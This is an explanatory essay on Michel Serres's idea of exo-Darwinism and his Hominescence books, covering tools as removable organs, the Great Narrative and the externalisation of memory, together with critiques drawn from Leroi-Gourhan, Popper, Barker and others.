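# Michel Serres's exo-Darwinism and the Hominescence books

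## Who was Michel Serres, and what are the Hominescence books about?

Michel Serres (1930–2019) was a French philosopher and historian of science. At about seventy he began a series of books on what human beings are and how they became so. In them he argued that people largely stopped adapting by changing their bodies once they began using tools to do work their bodies had done, and he called this exo-Darwinism. The idea appears throughout *Hominescence* (2001), *L'Incandescent* (2003) and *Rameaux* (2004). It is hard to follow without the books' wider discussion, which covers the age of the universe, the shape of the hand and the end of peasant farming.

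Serres grew up in Agen, in south-west France, where his father worked a barge on the Garonne. He entered the naval college in 1949 to study mathematics. According to Stanford University's *Renowned French philosopher, Stanford professor Michel Serres dies at 88* (2019), he left it for philosophy after reading Simone Weil's *Gravity and Grace*. He served as a naval officer between 1956 and 1958 and, according to Christopher Watkin, who has written a book on him, took part in the reopening of the Suez Canal. His 1968 doctoral thesis was on Leibniz, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher. He taught at Clermont-Ferrand, where Michel Foucault was a colleague, then took a chair in the history of science at the Sorbonne in 1969 and became a professor at Stanford in 1984. The Académie française elected him as one of its forty members in 1990. He wrote more than seventy books, and people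 in France recognised him in the street.

Serres's way of writing affects how a reader can test his claims. The literary scholar Steven Connor (2009), in *Michel Serres*, divides his career into analysis (the essays of the 1970s on science and culture), allegory (the 1980s) and augury, the prophetic manner of the later books. By the time of *Hominescence*, Serres argued mostly through images and the roots of words, and he seldom cited anyone. *Hombre y tiempo* (2004), a lecture he gave in Lima in June 2003, is the most convenient short statement of his whole position, and its only footnote of references lists two of his own books. The lecture defines nature by etymology. Because the word comes from the Latin for being born, Serres takes nature to be the sum of everything that has ever been born, from planets to species.

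He also liked to turn ideas into characters. Those in *L'Incandescent* include Pantope, who lives everywhere, and Panchrone, whose body combines many different ages. Watkin defends this habit in *Michel Serres*, the collection by Bensaude-Vincent, Korthals Altes and Webb (2024). He explains that, for Serres, a concept is a reduced version of the character who gives it life, and the manner of thinking is the substance of the philosophy. Critics have dismissed the habit as merely literary. The Hominescence books rarely give evidence alongside their claims about evolution, and the reader often has to work out whether an etymology illustrates an argument or replaces one.

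The three books belong to a set of four on the human, which ends with *Récits d'humanisme* (2006). The English translations appeared out of order: *The Incandescent* in 2018, *Hominescence* in 2019, *Branches* (*Rameaux* in French) in 2020 and *Humanistic Narratives* in 2025.

### *Hominescence*: what changed in fifty years

Serres formed the word "hominescence" by changing the ending of "hominization", the usual word for the long process by which the human species came to be. The "-sc-" in words like "adolescence" marks something that is only beginning. French Rights' *Hominescence*, a rights agency's description of the book, gives his two models as the adolescent on the way to adulthood and luminescence, in which a dark body starts to give off light. Hominescence is the stage that hominization has now reached, in which humans increasingly shape their own bodies, births and deaths.

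Serres claimed that the change in roughly the second half of the twentieth century was so large that observers missed it. In the Lima lecture he traces most of it to questions that scientists had asked. Answers to "what is matter?" led to nuclear weapons. Individuals had always feared death, and whole civilisations had died, but the species had never before been able to end itself. Answers to "what is life?" led to hygiene and medicine, which made people taller and longer-lived and changed their relation to pain. Procreation and descent changed as well. The same question led to industrial agriculture and then to biotechnology. Meanwhile, new communications turned millions of people into sources of information for one another, which Serres says made society as a whole a kind of teacher.

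The changes on Serres's list all came from economies, techniques and, in the end, what people collectively knew. Most of the book's argument rests on this shared origin, which differs from evolution as Darwin described it, where a species meets circumstances it did not choose. Serres specifies that he means a part of humanity, in "at least a corner" of the West. The rights agency adds that he warned of growing inequality between rich and poor countries.

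Serres ranked the end of farming highest among these changes. Most people in settled societies had worked the land since the Neolithic, some ten thousand years ago, but in the West they stopped within a century. Watkin, in *Michel Serres book excerpt*, puts the share of people who farmed at about half the population of Western countries in 1900, and in France at 8.3% by 1980 and 3.3% by 2000. Elsewhere Watkin reports a steeper fall, from 70% to under 1%, for France and three of its neighbours. The figures differ, but both sets show a decline, and Serres's argument depends only on that. He measured the size of a change by the age of the custom it ended. By that measure, the disappearance of the peasant was a bigger change than the Renaissance or the two world wars. The measure is odd, since plenty of old customs have vanished without much consequence, but farming had also determined where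 people lived, what they ate and how they reckoned time.

Farming also matters to the argument because it gave humans control over selection. When Neolithic farmers bred maize from a wild grass called teosinte, they decided which plants would have descendants, but they still had to wait for useful variations to turn up. Genetic engineering lets humans create the variations themselves. As Bellusci (2016) puts it in *Michel Serres*, humans first mastered selection and have now begun to master mutation, which makes them the only species capable of directing its own evolution. This is why the subtitle of the Lima lecture turns the philosopher Henri Bergson's phrase "creative evolution" into "the creator of evolution".

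Serres described the tools of this period as world-objects, a term he had coined in the 1970s. In *Revisiting The Natural Contract* he defines a world-object as a tool with a dimension "commensurable with one of the dimensions of the world", and gives four examples: a satellite is on the world's scale in speed, an atomic bomb in energy, the internet in space and nuclear waste in time. A hammer acts on whatever lies under it, whereas a thermonuclear war would reach everyone, including the people who started it. Connor (2008) writes in *Wherever* that Serres counted the bomb as the first world-object and added air pollution and mobile telephones to the list.

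Genetic engineering is not among the four examples, and it fits the definition less exactly. Its dimension would have to be time, but nuclear waste is on the world's scale because it lasts so long, while modifying a bacterium makes in months a change that might have taken evolution millions of years or never have happened. Genetic engineering does resemble the bomb in one way. People once had to take the survival of the species and the stock of living forms as given, and now their own actions can change both.

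Serres recalls that the Stoics separated the things that depend on us from the things that do not. Descartes hoped that science would enlarge the first group until humans became masters of nature. Serres thought this had largely happened, but it does not follow that people are now in control. In his words, "we depend, finally, on things that depend on us", a result that Descartes had not foreseen. The climate is the obvious example, since human activity alters it and people then have to live in it.

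### *L'Incandescent*: the Great Narrative and the hand

*Hominescence* covers about fifty years, and *L'Incandescent* sets that period against fifteen billion years. *L'Incandescent* opens with a three-year-old girl playing with a doll outside a farmhouse in the Alps. The doll is a day old, and the paint on the wall is seven years old. The house stands on the ruins of a mill, which replaced a monastery, which replaced a temple, and the stream beside it has cut its bed through Jurassic rock. Every object in the scene has a date, and the dates form one sequence.

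Serres called that sequence the Great Narrative (*Grand Récit*). It runs from the origin of the universe through the cooling of the planets, the first life and the evolution of species to the humans who left Africa and spread over the other continents. In *L'incandescent*, a talk that shares the book's title, Serres (2003) told an audience of scientists that the narrative became possible because researchers in all their disciplines had together learned, without quite noticing, to date the objects they studied. He proposed calling this dated knowledge a chronopaedia, because it forms a line rather than the circle suggested by the "cycle" in "encyclopaedia".

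Before Serres adopted the phrase *grand récit*, Jean-François Lyotard had used it for the sweeping stories of progress by which modern societies justify themselves, and had declared that nobody believed them any more. Watkin, in *The Pantasm*, warns against confusing the two uses, and Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues note that Serres took the phrase partly to mock postmodernism. Serres's narrative has no hero and no goal. Things could have gone otherwise at each fork, and the path seems necessary only in retrospect. Nobody could have predicted life by watching the young Earth, or apes by watching early life.

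To convey these timescales, Serres tells his audience to look at their own bodies. The structure of a seventy-year-old's DNA goes back four billion years, and the atoms are older still. He is generally loose with dates and quantities. In the talk he says the Big Bang forged the body's carbon and oxygen, which in fact formed later, inside stars. In Lima he says that if the whole narrative lasted one year, human cultures would fill some fractions of its last second. But he puts the narrative at fifteen billion years, so each second of that year would represent about 475 years, and four thousand years of written history would take more than eight seconds. That is still a tiny part of the year, so his point holds.

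Serres explains the place of humans in evolution with an argument about the hand. Evolution has shaped a crab's claw, an octopus's tentacle and a horse's hoof to suit particular niches, and a naturalist can tell from each limb's shape what it is for. The human hand has no comparable purpose. It can hold a hammer, guide a plough, play the violin, wield a scalpel, point a stranger down the right road or caress someone. Serres argues that the hand is good for everything because it is not specialised for any one task. The mouth has lost its specialisation too. It is a poor instrument beside a bird's beak or a shark's jaws, yet it can bite, kiss, whistle and speak any of a thousand languages.

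Serres calls this loss of fitness for one task despecialisation, drawing on the link between the words "species" and "specialise". Other animals become species by specialising, each for its own place, while humans lost their specialities and with them their place, so they can live anywhere if they make clothes and houses. Connor observes that only the dog and the fly have as wide a range, and that they have it because they travel with us.

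A hand that is "good for nothing" isn't necessarily "good for everything", since an organ with no special use might simply be useless. Something has to make the unspecialized hand skillful, and the obvious candidates are a brain that can learn new movements and a supply of things to hold. Serres includes both in the Lima lecture, where he describes the brain as a bag of assorted resources kept for any eventuality, and technique as another such bag outside the body. His argument about the hand is therefore better read as an explanation of why tools were worth having than as a complete account of human versatility.

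The title comes from the same idea. Serres found words like "deprogrammed" and "dedifferentiated" too complicated and chose an image instead. White light seems to have no colour, but a prism spreads it into all of them. The Latin for a bright white is *candidus*, so he called man "the incandescent". This led him to define the human as "a natural genus with cultural species". In biology, a genus is a group of related species divided by evolution. On this view, humans are by nature one undivided kind, and they vary in their languages, crafts and customs as other animals vary in their claws and beaks.

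The hand argument fits a little awkwardly with one of the merits Watkin finds in the Great Narrative. He argues that the narrative lets Serres define humans by their place in a shared story rather than by a capacity, such as reason or speech, that infants or the senile may lack. The hand argument still relies on a trait that is supposed to set humans apart from crabs and horses, although this trait is an absence and excludes fewer people than reason would.

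### *Rameaux*: the format and the branch

The Great Narrative is full of forks, and *Rameaux* ("boughs") is about what a fork is. Serres distinguishes between the format and the branch. The format is whatever repeats, "that for which repetition is law", such as laws of nature, standards of measurement, grammar, school discipline and the habits of a trade. The branch is what leaves the format and starts something new. Serres also describes the two as father and son. According to the notice for his lecture *Savoir, éducation, invention* (2005), he begins by praising the father's format, then immediately says that anyone who wants to invent must risk leaving it.

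The praise was sincere, because a poet needs metre to have a verse to bend, and notes can be dissonant only if there is a key. This idea draws on information theory, the mathematics of messages, which had shaped Serres's thinking for decades. A message that the receiver can predict completely carries no information, and a message with no pattern is noise. Watkin explains that anything worth saying falls between the two, because it has to use known forms to be understood and break them to tell the receiver something new.

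Most departures come to nothing, so Serres distinguishes an event, which may interrupt a routine and leave no trace, from an advent, which begins a history of its own. A successful branch starts as a rare accident, rich in information, and over time becomes a necessity that carries no new information. Farming would be a good example. No law required people to settle down and sow grain, but once they did, farming governed most lives for ten thousand years, until the changes described in *Hominescence* ended that.

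Serres never quite settled whether all these branches grow from one trunk. In the 1970s and 1980s he insisted that time is plural, that a river, a body and a city each have their own time, and that no single clock measures them all. The Great Narrative, however, puts everything on one dated line. Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues read format and branch as his attempt to hold both views, and conclude that it is not clear which he favors. This doubt also affects exo-Darwinism, because Serres's case for tools depends on comparing the few minutes it takes to chip a cutting stone with the millions of years evolution might need to grow a cutting edge on the hand, and that comparison needs a single clock.

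## How does exo-Darwinism work, and is it Darwinian?

In *Hominescence*, as quoted by Bellusci, Serres defines exo-Darwinism as the "original movement of organs towards objects" that put the means of adaptation outside the body. An animal needs claws to dig or fur to keep warm, but a human can use tools or clothes, which can then change instead of the body.

Serres also used "exo-Darwinism" more loosely. In *El tiempo humano*, the Spanish translation of an essay that overlaps with the Lima lecture, Serres (2014) writes that people continually transform their tools by "this kind of exo-Darwinism". Here the word covers what happens to tools after a function has moved into them. Exo-Darwinism in the stricter sense need not involve this, since a function might pass into an object without the object then evolving in anything like Darwin's way.

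### From the fist to the hammer

In the simplest cases, a stone takes over from the fist and a lever from the forearm. Serres calls this externalisation *appareillage*, in a passage quoted in Barker's *Michel Serres and the Philosophy of Technology* (2023). The French word is a pun that suggests devices (*appareils*), the likeness (*pareil*) between a device and the organ it stands in for, and a ship getting under way (*appareiller*). The likeness is the weakest part of the pun, because although a hammer looks a little like a fist on a forearm, a wheel looks nothing like the hips, knees and feet whose work it does.

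Serres thought that tools leave the body. This differs from the common description of tools as extensions of the body, because an extension stays attached. Once somebody has made a hammer, other people can copy it, lengthen the handle or find a use for it that its maker never thought of, without anyone's body having to change.

The idea that technique moves the body's parts and functions outside it is an old one, which Guchet (2024) calls the classical conception. Guchet applies it to transplants, artificial organs and the "organs-on-chips" that laboratories use to test drugs. A transplant surgeon takes a part out of the body, whereas a hammer moves only a function outside it. The fist can still punch, but a person with a hammer no longer needs it to be good at breaking stones.

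Serres took his version from the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, whose *Gesture and Speech* argues that upright posture came first in human evolution and made the later growth of the brain possible. In his account, standing upright freed the hands to carry and make things. The hands could also grasp food, which the jaws had done before, so the face could shorten and the mouth could be used for speech.

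Leroi-Gourhan treated inventions as biological events. In a passage that Barker quotes, he calls the plough, the windmill and the sailing ship "mutations of that external organism" which, in humans, takes the place of the physiological body. This idea contains most of exo-Darwinism, decades before Serres named it. Serres added an estimate of the time and deaths saved when tools evolve instead of bodies, and he traced how this process in turn affects the body, including height, pain and length of life. For Barker, this attention to the physical body sets Serres apart from the many philosophers and media theorists who had asked how technology changes thinking.

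### What a tool saves

In the Lima lecture, Serres asks what it would take for evolution to give people a hand sharp enough to cut with. The right mutations would have to arise by chance, and they might never do so. If they did, the people who had them would have to replace those who didn't, which would take as long as the life of a species. Someone who chips a stone gets a cutting edge in minutes, and nobody has to die for lack of one. Serres therefore defines technique as a tremendous saving of death and time.

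Exo-Darwinism saves death because a useful tool can spread to the neighbours. A useful mutation spreads only through the descendants of whoever has it, so everyone else's line has to dwindle. Natural selection also can't pass on what someone has learned to people outside their family, as happened in early aviation. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and the Wright brothers, who were not related to him, studied his work and built a better aircraft.

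Serres overstates how much death selection requires. Selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, so a variant can disappear without anyone dying early. He also leaves out the deaths that tools cause. He offers his calculation as good news to cautious people who "weep over accidents and fear risks", but a spear can take lives as well as save them, and he describes the thermonuclear bomb earlier in the same lecture.

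Serres's favourite illustration is flight. Birds took millions of years to grow wings and feathers, while people can build an aircraft in a few months. In *Hominescence* he points out that some reptile bodies had to disappear as winged ones came into being. When humans fly, the new form appears in the machine, and the human body stays as it was. Because the aircraft does the flying, its passengers are under no pressure to get better at it. Serres adds that success hides how much time was saved, since nobody crossing the Pacific at eleven thousand metres has any reason to think about the hundreds of millions of years that might have given humans wings.

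Serres's comparison isn't quite like for like, because it sets the millions of years a lineage took to evolve wings against the few months engineers need to build one aircraft of a kind they already understand. The closer equivalent to building one aircraft is a chick growing its wings in the egg, which takes about three weeks. If we count from the first metalworkers, aircraft took some thousands of years to develop, which is still faster than the evolution of wings by a thousand times or more.

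It is less clear what people saved. Nothing suggests that humans were evolving wings, so the aircraft didn't save them any waiting. Serres half concedes this when he says that technique recovers these vast durations "at least virtually". His figure is best read as the time evolution would have taken to give humans the same ability.

Aircraft also differ from hammers, and the word "externalisation" really suits only hammers. People had fists before they had hammers, but they could never fly with their bodies, so the first aircraft did not move a function out of the body. Aircraft supply an organ that humans never had. Serres's definition is wide enough to include both cases because it refers to "means of adaptation".

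### Clothes, fur and the removable organ

Tools develop faster than organs, and Serres thought they had another advantage because people can put them down. He calls a tool a removable organ. Evolution takes a very long time to produce a pincer, and the crab then can't remove it, even if it no longer needs one.

Serres's example is clothing. A male lion can't take off his mane, so he overheats if he runs for long, and he lies asleep in his fur "waiting for the machine to cool". People can hunt all day or travel through the tropics because they can undress. Serres lists the usual explanations for why people dress at all, including snow, modesty, hygiene and the wish to hide defects, and declines to choose between them.

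Serres instead reasons as a mathematician might. He starts with a single cause, the cold, to explain clothes. He then lets the cause vary, so that the covering becomes a function of temperature, as it is for the many animals that grow a thick coat for winter and a thin one for summer. But weather, work and company often change within a day, too fast for any coat to grow in response. Serres concludes that the variation itself is the cause, and that people dress so that they can quickly undress and dress again.

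From this he defines the essence of use as availability. To use a thing is to have it at one's disposal, to pick up and put down as needed. He plays on the French *jeu*, which means both a game and the slack between two parts of a machine. Language, he says, has the same slack between signs and their meanings, and he calls it a "pre-availability".

Serres's argument explains why clothes are worth having better than it explains why anyone first put them on. The first person to wrap up in a skin was presumably cold, and the pleasure of being able to take it off came later. The argument works well as an account of why the habit lasted and spread to so many climates. Serres says little about the considerable drawbacks of removable clothing, which can be lost or stolen in a way that an animal's fur can't.

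### How tools act back on the body

Humans are not the only animals with removable organs. Serres concedes in Lima that woodpeckers and bonobos make genuine tools. Unlike these animals, he argues, people never stop making tools, keep the old ones, and cross them with one another in a "moving fabric" that develops at its own pace. An aircraft, for example, combines an engine, a wing, a compass and a radio, each with a separate history.

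The concession makes it harder to defend a stronger claim in *Hominescence*, that the first tools made humans "leave evolution so as to enter into culture". If other animals make tools and go on evolving, toolmaking can't be an exit from evolution. Dubois (2020) argues that technique is older than humans and evolved together with them, and that treating it as a human product gives the impression of a "miraculous exit" from nature. Dubois even counts upright walking as a technique, which each generation had to learn and which long drove the evolution leading to humans. On that view, Leroi-Gourhan's starting point, the posture that freed the hand, was already technical.

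Serres thought that the body kept changing after it had handed over its functions. Once people had made enough tools and shelters, these formed an environment that began to act on the population that had produced it. Tucker, in *(Re)thinking Body-Technology Relations with Michel Serres*, quotes his claim that the surroundings people have made now shape their bodies more than nature does. Serres describes a loop that sustains itself and speeds up, running through lifeless objects such as the cut stone and the aircraft, signs on parchment or on the internet, and living things such as maize and clones.

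This is compatible with the claim that tool users' bodies change little, if one separates what people inherit from what happens to them as they grow up. Most of Serres's examples of the loop are changes that happen as people grow up. City dwellers have softer muscles than country people, and average height in industrial countries has risen by nearly four inches. A city dweller's child who grew up on a farm would have a farmer's muscles, so the difference in muscles does not come from natural selection.

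*Hominescence* presents the taller body as new, but France's natural history museum, quoted in the essay *Qui était l'humain?*, explains that people are regaining the stature they had before the Neolithic, thanks to better food and fewer childhood diseases. If so, people became shorter in one environment they had made, the early farm, and have grown taller again in another. This supports the idea of a loop in which people change their environment and it changes their bodies, but it also makes the present look less like a threshold.

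The museum also says it is wrong to think humans no longer evolve. They evolve slowly, and more slowly in today's large populations than in the small, isolated groups of the past. The essay that quotes the museum adds that medicine and contraception have greatly changed how selection works. Tools can also create new selection pressures. Where people kept cattle and drank the milk, adults who could digest it left more descendants, and the ability became common. So technique has removed some selection pressures on the body and added others, but it has not taken humans out of evolution.

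Serres's conclusion, that people end up depending on things that depend on them, follows from the loop. In Lima he extends it to time, saying that humans now depend on a duration, the pace of change in their surroundings, that depends more and more on them. This dependence is hard to reconcile with his account of use. A hunter could put down a spear, but someone who lives on the twentieth floor can't set aside the lift and the water pump, and a city can't set aside its sewers. As people combine tools and build their lives around them, these external organs become about as hard to remove as internal ones.

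### Variation, inheritance and selection

For Darwin's theory to apply, individuals must vary, their offspring must inherit some of the variation, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. Tools vary, but inheritance is harder to find because a hammer has no offspring. A smith makes the next hammer, and only the smith's knowledge carries over from the old one.

In the "Gesture and Program" chapter of *Gesture and Speech*, Leroi-Gourhan says that tools exist only as part of a cycle of operations, and that we can learn no more about that cycle from a tool than we can learn about a swift horse from its skeleton. The gesture makes the tool effective. If he is right, people inherit ways of working, and a hammer in a museum is a physical trace of one. This counts against Serres's picture of objects that go off to live a life of their own, since they depend on people learning to make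 and use them.

Ways of working also spread differently from genes. An apprentice can learn from a stranger and pass on an improvement made last week. Trades borrow from each other too, as when aircraft builders took the petrol engine from cars and the wing from gliders. Birds have never acquired sonar from bats in this way. Separate lines of technology keep merging, which animal lineages seldom do, although a row of railway carriages arranged by date may look like a row of fossil horses.

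Selection fits Darwin's scheme more easily. Buyers, armies and accidents all help determine which designs people keep making. These choices are often deliberate, but Darwin's scheme allows for that, and he opened *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of domestic animals. The first maize growers also chose deliberately among variants they had not planned.

Planned invention is the main difficulty in calling exo-Darwinism Darwinian, because inventors produce even the variants with a purpose. Serres himself says that evolution worked without aims, through chance and necessity, and that people have put their "more or less rational" projects in its place. Bellusci takes this to mean that exo-Darwinism inserts purpose into a nature that has none. But Darwin's theory was important because it explained how things that look designed could come about without a designer, and tools such as hammers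 don't need that explanation because people design them.

Two earlier writers had much the same idea. Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and biologist, argued in 1945 that humans had adapted mainly through artificial aids to their senses and limbs, which develop far faster than anatomy. He called this exosomatic evolution, meaning evolution outside the body. The philosopher Karl Popper took up the word in his 1965 lecture *Of Clouds and Clocks*. He said that people grow spectacles and telescopes where another species would have to grow better eyes, and paper and libraries instead of better memories. "Exosomatic evolution" is a more careful term than "exo-Darwinism" because it specifies where the change takes place but leaves open how it happens.

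Popper also tried to explain how it happens. He thought that amoebas and scientists both meet a problem, try out solutions and eliminate the errors. The amoeba dies with its error, while the scientist can let a theory die instead. This account includes the saving of death that Serres describes, but it also gives a mechanism, and it explains planned invention better than anything in Serres. A trial can be fully deliberate as long as its author doesn't know in advance whether it will work. Lilienthal planned his gliders with great care, but he still had to test them by jumping off a hill. Serres comes close to this idea when he describes technical activity as a brief inventive intention "followed by" a period of adjustment, but he doesn't develop it.

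Tools evolve in a way that resembles Darwin's in this broad sense of trial and elimination, but not in the strict sense, since people foresee some of the variation and merge the lineages at will. The two Spanish translations of Serres's text differ on the name. In both, he says that the stock of resources people keep inside the body is called gestures, skills and brain "in Darwinian terms". For the stock outside the body, called technique, the essay has "exo-Darwinist" and the Lima lecture has "extra-Darwinian". The "exo-" could mean Darwinism carried on outside the body or a way out of Darwinism. His arguments about time and death support the second reading much better, because they all depend on the differences between technique and natural selection.

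### Whose body?

Barker objects that Serres, like Leroi-Gourhan, imagines a single able-bodied, normal tool user and doesn't seriously address how disability, gender and race affect a person's relation to technology. Serres liked to say that a ball makes a group of people into a team. Barker asks what happens when the rugby ball leaves some players out, or when a university puts its lectures online in a form that some students can't use. The French technology blog Opinions Libres similarly objects that Serres's account of digital tools doesn't mention the people each new stage leaves behind, both those who have no access to it and those who overuse it.

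Serres could reply, Barker suggests, that if technology makes people human, then technology that excludes some people also makes people human, and the humanity it makes is divided. Exclusion would then be part of hominization rather than an oversight in the theory. Barker adds that technology may not be making us human in the way it should, and he leaves the question of how it should to philosophers.

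The reply gives exclusion a place in the account, but if hominization includes both letting people in and keeping them out, it is hard to say what arrangement of technology could count against it. The removable organ may offer Serres a better defence. If everyone lives by means of organs outside the body, then a wheelchair is the same sort of thing as a pair of shoes, and the person who uses it is no exception among humans. But someone who breathes with a ventilator can't put it down the way a walker can take off shoes, and Serres, who finds the essence of use in the freedom to put a tool down, has in mind a user who could manage without it.

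## What did Serres think we lose and gain when memory leaves the head?

Serres thought that memory had moved from the body into objects such as books, just as the power to strike had moved from the fist into the hammer. Someone who owns a book doesn't need to know it by heart. He made this argument for some twenty years, often in talks to teachers and engineers. He presented it to Quebec's colleges in 1997, at the École Polytechnique in 2005, and at the fortieth anniversary of Inria, the French computing institute, in December 2007. An address he gave in March 2011 became *Petite Poucette* (2012), a short book that sold very widely. The title, a feminine form of Tom Thumb, was his affectionate name for the student who types messages with both thumbs.

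### Writing, printing, computing

Serres (1998), in *Quelle sera l'organisation collégiale du XXIe siècle*, the text of the Quebec lecture, compares the things that carry information to the tools of manual work. Most tools since the Neolithic had used high energies, to crack nuts, move vehicles or blow things up, whereas pens and parchment used the tiny energies of information. Serres suspected that people had underrated pens and parchment because three centuries of physics had trained them to look at high energies first. Ledru (2008), in *Retour sur le forum des 40 ans de l'INRIA*, recalls that Serres won over the Inria audience by similarly using past revolutions to explain the present one.

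In *Petite Poucette*, Serres (2011) describes the bard or scholar before writing as a living library. Once people could write things down, they had less need to memorize them. In exchange they gained cities, states, the law of Moses, money, formal proof and, among the Greeks, education as a deliberate practice.

Serres described a medieval student who listened to a lecture standing, with his hands behind his back, and could repeat it to a friend word for word seven or eight years later. People lost this skill once printers put lectures in books, but they gained experimental physics, the Reformation, the great voyages and the first big banks. With computers, he thought, people were losing memory a third time, and perhaps also losing imagination to the images on their screens and reason to machines that calculate. He couldn't say what they would gain this time, though he took the recent appearance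 of many new sciences as a good sign.

Serres gives no source for the student's feat, and it is hard to believe that a whole lecture hall could do the same. Medieval universities had a busy trade in renting out textbooks, section by section, for students to copy. Students with such good memories would have had little need for it.

The gains are real, but they don't reliably follow soon after a new way of storing information appears. Mesopotamian scribes were writing more than two thousand years before the first coins or Greek proofs. The Incas used knotted cords to govern an empire with cities. Chinese printing preceded Gutenberg by several centuries without starting a scientific revolution. Serres says that a new carrier of information "conditioned" what followed. If he means that it was one condition among several, his claim survives most of these counterexamples, but it doesn't tell us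 which gain to expect from which loss.

Writing may have begun by recording things that people had never remembered well, rather than by taking over what they already remembered. In *The Expanding Memory*, a chapter of *Gesture and Speech*, Leroi-Gourhan points out that the earliest texts record accounts, debts to gods and men, dynasties and lists of penalties. The Sumerians left no cookery recipes or metalworking manuals from that time, because people already kept such knowledge in oral memory. If he is right, the loss of memory came later, when people began to write down the rest.

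### Montaigne's shelves

Serres's favourite example is the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne, who preferred a well-made head to a well-filled one. Before Gutenberg, a historian had to know Thucydides and Tacitus by heart, and a student of physics had to know Aristotle. In *Petite Poucette*, Serres says that Montaigne, who had printed copies, needed to remember only where a volume stood on the shelf, which is easier than remembering what is in it. Search engines reduce the load on memory more radically, because people no longer have to remember where the book is.

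When Montaigne recommends a well-made head in the *Essays*, he is discussing how to choose a tutor, and the reasons he gives have nothing to do with printing. He complained that schoolmasters filled the memory and left the understanding empty, and he held that to know by heart is not to know. Seneca, whom he read closely, had already written that remembering is different from knowing, nearly fourteen centuries before Gutenberg. Printing can't explain why anybody gave this advice, though it may have made the advice easier to follow.

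### "The crushing obligation to remember"

Serres presents these losses as gains by adding a step to Leroi-Gourhan's story, in which upright posture freed the hands and the hands then freed the mouth to talk. In the Renaissance, he says, people escaped "the crushing obligation to remember" and, once free, invented modern physics, experiment and laws. He adds that if computers take over reasoning too, people will also escape the obligation to gather examples under a concept, leaving a "man without faculties" who is empty and free to invent.

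Serres illustrates this with the legend of Saint Denis, the bishop who picked up his own severed head and held it out before the crowd. In the same way, Serres says, we now put our old head, full of memory, images and calculation, on the desk in front of us. He asks who in Saint Denis was looking at the head, and answers that it was a new subject, transparent and "unthinkable for the moment".

The step from the mouth to memory is harder to follow than the earlier ones. The mouth that used to grasp is the same mouth that talks, and Serres likewise says that the freed memory does the inventing. But inventing physics takes much more than memory. His claim makes better sense if the person as a whole now has something to spare, such as time or attention. That would mean remembering used up what inventing needs, which Serres doesn't argue for.

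The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein offered a rival explanation of the gain. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), she argued that printing helped astronomers because it let them put identical copies of rival tables on one desk, compare them and correct the errors. On her account, the benefit came from a better store outside the head, so astronomers would have gained it even if they had kept memorising as much as before.

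Serres answered people who regretted the losses by comparing progress to crossing from one mountain to another. When a new peak appears across the valley, he told the Quebec teachers, those on the old one must come down before they can start climbing it, while those who never managed the first climb are already at the bottom. The scholars of the Sorbonne, stuffed with memory, missed the Renaissance in this way. The comparison is a good account of why experts often misjudge a change, but it also gives Serres a reason to discount any expert's objection before hearing it, even though some of the old achievements were worth keeping.

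In the 2011 address he gave a similar reply to teachers who say that pupils lack the mental functions to take in what they find online. He told them they mustn't say so, because those functions change along with the medium. But a function can change for the worse. Serres knew this, since earlier in the same address he accused adults of having "meticulously destroyed" young people's attention with television, by cutting images to seven seconds and answers to fifteen. He gave no reason to think the web can't do the same, though his argument depends on one.

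### Do searchable examples replace concepts?

Serres also argued that external memory reduces our need for concepts. In Quebec, he said it had taken him a long time to see that an idea, like a library or a university, concentrates memory in one place. The idea of a circle contains all round things, so whoever has the idea needn't remember the things. He called this an economy of thought. In a passage of *Rameaux* that Barker quotes, he concludes that "to understand thousands of examples, we have less need for a concept", because machines now hold the examples and let us look at each in full detail.

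Serres thought that concepts strip away the details of particular things, and that with enough memory nobody would have to leave those details out. A circle, for example, is the set of points at a fixed distance *r* from a centre (*a*, *b*), or, as an equation, (*x* − *a*)² + (*y* − *b*)² = *r*². Three numbers specify any circle on the page, which takes far less memory than storing images of many plates and wheels. But a student with ten million photographs of plates, wheels and ponds can see every chip and dent that the equation leaves out. If she wants to know about ponds, which are never quite circular, the photographs are more useful than the equation.

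If she measures around and across each plate, though, she will get a long list of ratios close to 3.14. The list doesn't show that the next plate must give the same result, whereas a proof from the definition does. So besides saving memory, the concept lets people draw conclusions about things they haven't seen, which a larger store of examples doesn't by itself allow.

They also use it to search. The student found her photographs by asking for round things. Someone who lacks the concept may not know what to ask for. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a first course to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped ramp problems together and spring problems together. The doctoral students grouped a ramp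 problem with a spring problem because both called for the conservation of energy. An undergraduate stuck on the ramp problem would search for ramps and miss the worked example with the spring, which might be the one that helps.

Plato raised the general difficulty in the *Meno*, where Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is. Search engines have eased it, since people can often describe what they want in their own words and get back the proper term. But these searches still depend on a concept, now built into the machine by engineers who have decided what counts as similar to what. Serres wrote only of "less need" for concepts, and he was right about storing examples. To find them, the searcher still needs a concept, either their own or the search engine's.

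### Plato and Stiegler

The oldest famous complaint about external memory is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. In the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's retelling, in CNRS Le journal's *Le numérique nous fait-il perdre la mémoire*, the king answers that writing will weaken true memory and give people only the appearance of wisdom. Socrates adds that if you question a written text, you only get the same words again.

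Serres accepts the first charge, since he thinks memory did weaken. But he replies that Plato was in no position to complain, because writing made Plato's own philosophy possible. The dialogues show Socrates as a talkative old master who refuses to write, and readers know him only because someone else seems to have taken notes.

He came to the second charge late. In 2011 he told his audience that all knowledge was on the web, open to everyone, and so in a sense "already transmitted". Speaking to Abiteboul and Dowek (2018) in *Les mutations du cognitif*, he said that information is not yet knowledge and that nobody has built the bridge between them. He described an evening on law and the environment, organised by the politician Laurent Fabius, with jurists, philosophers and sociologists but no scientists. Fabius said that they had information. Serres replied, as Thamus might have, that they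 did not have knowledge.

The later remark fits better with what he had said before 2011. In Quebec he listed the distances that used to separate people from learning, among them kilometres, money, class and fear. He said the new technologies were shrinking many of these, but the main one was the size of science and culture, and only austere training and lasting enthusiasm would close it. Olivier Ezratty, who summarised the 2005 lecture in Opinions Libres' *Exo-Darwinisme Numérique* (2007), likewise notes that people who use Google still have to read and absorb what they find.

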